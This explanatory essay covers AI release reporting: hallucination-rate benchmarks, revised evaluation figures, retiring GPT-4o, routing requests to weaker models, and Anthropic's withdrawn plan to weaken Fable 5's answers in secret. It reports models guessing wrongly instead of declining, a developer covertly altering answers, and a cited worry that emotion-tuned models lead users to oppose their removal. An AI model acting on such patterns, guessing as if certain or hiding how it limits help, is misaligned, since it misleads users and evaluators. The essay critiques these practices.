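Users need to know what a model does when it lacks an answer, because a confident guess can look exactly like knowledge. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't get right:

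hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

A stronger model can guess wrongly on a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, with 79% of answers right, and has the best net score, 67, on a scale that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. That is about 57% of the questions it didn't get right, though because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. The rate for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by comparison, was 8%.

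The pattern was similar on the previous version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model in September, at 67%, while a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. But strong models don't have to guess this much, since two of Google's Gemini 4 models have a hallucination rate of 4% on the new version.

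A model with a low hallucination rate can still give unreliable answers. Of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, so about 13% of those answers are wrong. Suppose a small model gets 20 right and guesses wrongly on 8% of the other 80, or about 6. About 24% of its answers are wrong, and it gives no full answer to the remaining 74 questions. A release note should report how often the model was right, was wrong and declined to answer.

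Ordinary tests encourage guessing, as Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it launched the benchmark. If a right answer earns 1 point, a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points on average when wrong answers score 0, but loses 0.8 points when each wrong answer deducts 1 point. A developer that trains for high scores on tests that don't penalize wrong answers may therefore teach its model to guess.

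### What scores leave out

Many qualities that users notice are hard to score. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update that improved tone, relevance and conversational flow, and note that problems with these qualities "don't always show up in benchmarks".

People usually learn about a model's character by using it and sharing examples. The public couldn't do this with Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic added an "Impressions" section to the model's system card in April 2026, with observations from staff across the company. Some of these included practical advice that benchmark scores couldn't convey.

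Engineers got the most from Mythos Preview when they gave it a goal and a way to check progress, then left it alone for hours. When they worked with it step by step, the benefits were less clear, and some found it too slow. Its mistakes had also become subtler and took longer to find. Several engineers said checking its work, rather than the model's ability, now limited how much they got done. Anthropic's reliability engineers still couldn't leave it in charge of live systems, because it often mistook correlation for causation. A company that read this would know to give the model long jobs and set aside time for review.

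The section's weakness is that readers can't tell how common these experiences were. Anthropic chose excerpts that were striking, revealing or amusing, and told readers to treat the observations as illustrations that don't count for or against its formal tests. It also included a self-description that Mythos Preview wrote after reading staff discussions, and warned that the model's stories tend to be overly neat. A day after publication, Anthropic removed one quotation because it had come from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic could keep the anecdotes and add a count, such as how many of 50 engineers found the model too slow for step-by-step work.

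### Saying how sure the developer is

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the figure had changed to 2% about three hours later and was back to 4.2% by the next evening. The figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. The temporary figures made Astra seem to hallucinate about a fifth as often as Sol, rather than about a third as often.

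OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the scaffold and the run, and that it had revised the figures to give its best estimates. That is reasonable, but a shift of two points can halve a rate of 4%. Readers also couldn't judge whether the change was due to chance. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of test items. A rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way with 500 items, but about 0.6 points with 5,000.

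A model's settings can affect its score more than chance does. OpenAI revised Sol's score on its own version of ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered changing it back because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. According to a note on the launch post, the scores are the best achieved at any reasoning level. Someone who uses the default level may get worse results, so developers should publish the default score as well.

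Some of OpenAI's changes made its competitors look better, so not every revision was self-serving. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common and that developers should report what changed in the test when they revise a score.

METR keeps a dated list of updates and corrections on the same page as its time horizon results. It also put its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the chart itself, where readers can see it at a glance. But people can easily leave out the warning when they repeat the number elsewhere, so METR could also publish long horizons only as a range.

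METR also corrects likely misreadings on the page. An 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. A missing model isn't necessarily weak, because METR doesn't have time to test every model. Similarly, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience, it wrote beside the chart that most scores had fallen because the questions had changed, not because the models had got worse.

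### Withdrawing a model people rely on

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from consumers' ChatGPT accounts with no transition period. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that existing GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original ChatGPT.

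Many users protested. Some had come to see GPT-4o as a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others had built their work around it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, describes people who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and developing prompts for it, then lost the benefit of that work overnight. Paying customers also argued that they should be able to choose their own tools.

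Within a week, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for all paying users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed the model again (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). He also said ChatGPT would start to show which model was answering.

On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. Organisations had 64 days, until 3 April, to keep using it in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Nothing changed for developers who used the model through the API. OpenAI gave the shortest notice to individual users, including those most attached to the model. It is hard to call 15 days "plenty" of notice for a model people had used for up to 641 days.

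The protests don't show that GPT-4o was better than its successors. Many users called the newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) measured such claims, apparently for the first time in a published study, and, as its title indicates, rejected the common explanation that the newer models were less empathetic. The paper also cites a warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment itself a safety concern. OpenAI can have good reasons to retire a model that many people love, but those people still need time to save their work and adapt.

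A new model can disrupt people's work even when it is better. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic advised developers to remove instructions telling earlier models to check their own work, because Claude Opus 5 already does this and the instructions would make it check too much. A developer who switched models without removing them would pay for the extra checking without knowing why. Customers can find such problems by testing both models during a period when both are available. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited period like this for organisations, and individual users could benefit from one too.

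### When another model answers

Users need to know when Fable 5 passes a request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, or they will blame Fable 5 for Opus 4.8's mistakes. Anthropic's apps show a notice, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's instructions, quoted by Constellation Research, the conversation then stays on Opus 4.8 until the user changes it back. Someone who misses the notice could therefore use the weaker model for the rest of the conversation, even for harmless questions. Returning to Fable 5 automatically would avoid this, but a user with several related questions might then see repeated notices.

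When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered instead. The announcement didn't mention a further safeguard against people using Fable 5 to build frontier AI models, which Anthropic disclosed only in the 319-page system card. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would secretly make the answers less useful, for example by altering the prompt or changing the model's internal signals. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, preserves the original wording, which described the safeguard as "not visible to the user".

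Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations might have been larger than the average suggests. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users.

Researchers objected within hours. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the secrecy "appalling", and critics argued that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell them that it won't, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. As with the other safeguards, flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 and users would be notified.

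*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly, with few false alarms, and release the model sooner. This is a real advantage, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms after the change.

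The secrecy caused larger problems. A user whose harmless request triggered the safeguard by mistake would have had no reason to report the error. An outside evaluator who tested Fable 5 on AI research might have measured the weakened version and concluded that the model lacked the ability. Once users know that a developer sometimes weakens answers in secret, they can't be sure whether a bad answer is the best the model can do.

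Anthropic updated the system card on 11 June and listed the edits at the front, including the changed safeguard, so readers can see that the document once described something different. But the update replaced most of the original description, so anyone who wants to know what Anthropic first announced has to look for copies elsewhere. Keeping every old version online would solve this.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says the model should be open about any way it isn't fully helping. Anthropic trained the model towards this standard and then added a safeguard that worked against it. Forethought wants developers to promise not to secretly weaken or alter answers, to prominently disclose every measure that weakens or alters them, and to publish standards for the whole product as well as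 the model. Outsiders would struggle to check such a promise, because a slightly worse answer looks much like ordinary variation. But the promise would still give employees a clear rule to cite if they found the company breaking it.

OpenAI had a similar problem in February 2026. It sent some GPT-5.3-Codex requests that looked like risky hacking to the older GPT-5.2. It told users about this in its documentation, but notices inside the product came later. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of its command-line tool showed them at first, and other versions were to follow within days. OpenAI also rerouted some whole accounts rather than single requests, so a security specialist could get the older model for unrelated work. OpenAI would have avoided the confusion by building the notice before switching on the safeguard.

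### Warning third parties

People who neither develop nor use a model can't prepare for its new abilities unless someone tells them. When researchers had an AI agent publish an iPhone app, they told Apple four weeks before releasing their results. The warning was specific and private, and it gave Apple time to act before others copied the experiment.

Such a warning should include what an ability costs to use. If someone made 3,000 simple apps at $25 each and submitted them to an app store, reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 extra hours. A store that knows this can decide whether to hire more reviewers, charge for submissions or limit how many apps a new account can submit. It also needs enough time to act, so four weeks' notice is too short if training new reviewers takes two months.

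Anthropic combined a warning with help in Project Glasswing. OpenAI warned a wider audience in its launch post for Astra, writing that models like it make weaknesses easier to exploit and that defenders urgently need to adapt. It also named tasks the launch version could help defenders with, such as secure code review and patching. A public warning can reach anyone, including volunteers who maintain small projects, but it doesn't identify which part of their own system is at risk.

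A developer can first warn the owners of the systems most likely to be affected, privately and in detail, and then publish a general warning when it releases the model. A detailed public warning could help attackers before the owners have had time to respond. But if the developer waits too long to warn the public, everyone else is left unprepared, especially if a competitor is about to release a model with the same ability.

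### A worked release note

The following note is for Tern 4, a model from Fernhill, both of them invented. The figures for difficult tax questions show why one score isn't enough. Tern 4 is right more often than its predecessor, but it guesses wrongly on 60% of the questions it can't answer, up from 30%.

> Tern 4 becomes Fernhill's default model today, 2 March. It can prepare a small company's monthly accounts from its bank statements and receipts. In Fernhill's tests, it got 164 of 200 sets of accounts right (82%), compared with 58 (29%) for Tern 3. Each set took about 40 minutes and cost $6. The 82% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way and applies to the "high" effort setting. At the default setting, Tern 4 got 150 sets right (75%). All the companies had fewer than 50 employees and came from two countries. Fernhill has not tested jobs that last more than a day, or several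 copies of the model working on the same accounts. Better tools or prompts may let Tern 4 do more than these tests show. Fernhill will repeat the tests in June, and if it changes a figure on this page, it will keep the old one beside it and explain why. Users should check accounts before filing them, because in 27 of the 36 failures the totals balanced even though an entry was wrong. Refunds and payments in foreign currencies caused most of the mistakes. Tax advice also needs checking, because Tern 4 often gives a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know". On 500 difficult tax questions, it gave 350 right answers, 90 wrong ones and 60 replies of "I don't know", compared with 250, 75 and 175 for Tern 3. Tern 4 asks fewer questions before it starts work, so any special requirements should go in the first message. Developers can delete instructions to check work twice, which now make the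 model slower without improving the results. Tern 3 remains available on every plan until 2 September. It will also answer requests about hacking, which are about 1% of requests overall but about 25% of those from security professionals. Users will see a notice each time, and their next request will go back to Tern 4. The API names the model that answered. Tern 4 can also fill in and submit online tax forms for about $2 each. Fernhill told the tax authorities in both countries about this six weeks ago and gave them access for testing. Anyone who runs a website and thinks Tern 4 is causing problems there can use the contact form below without an account, and a member of staff will reply within one working day.
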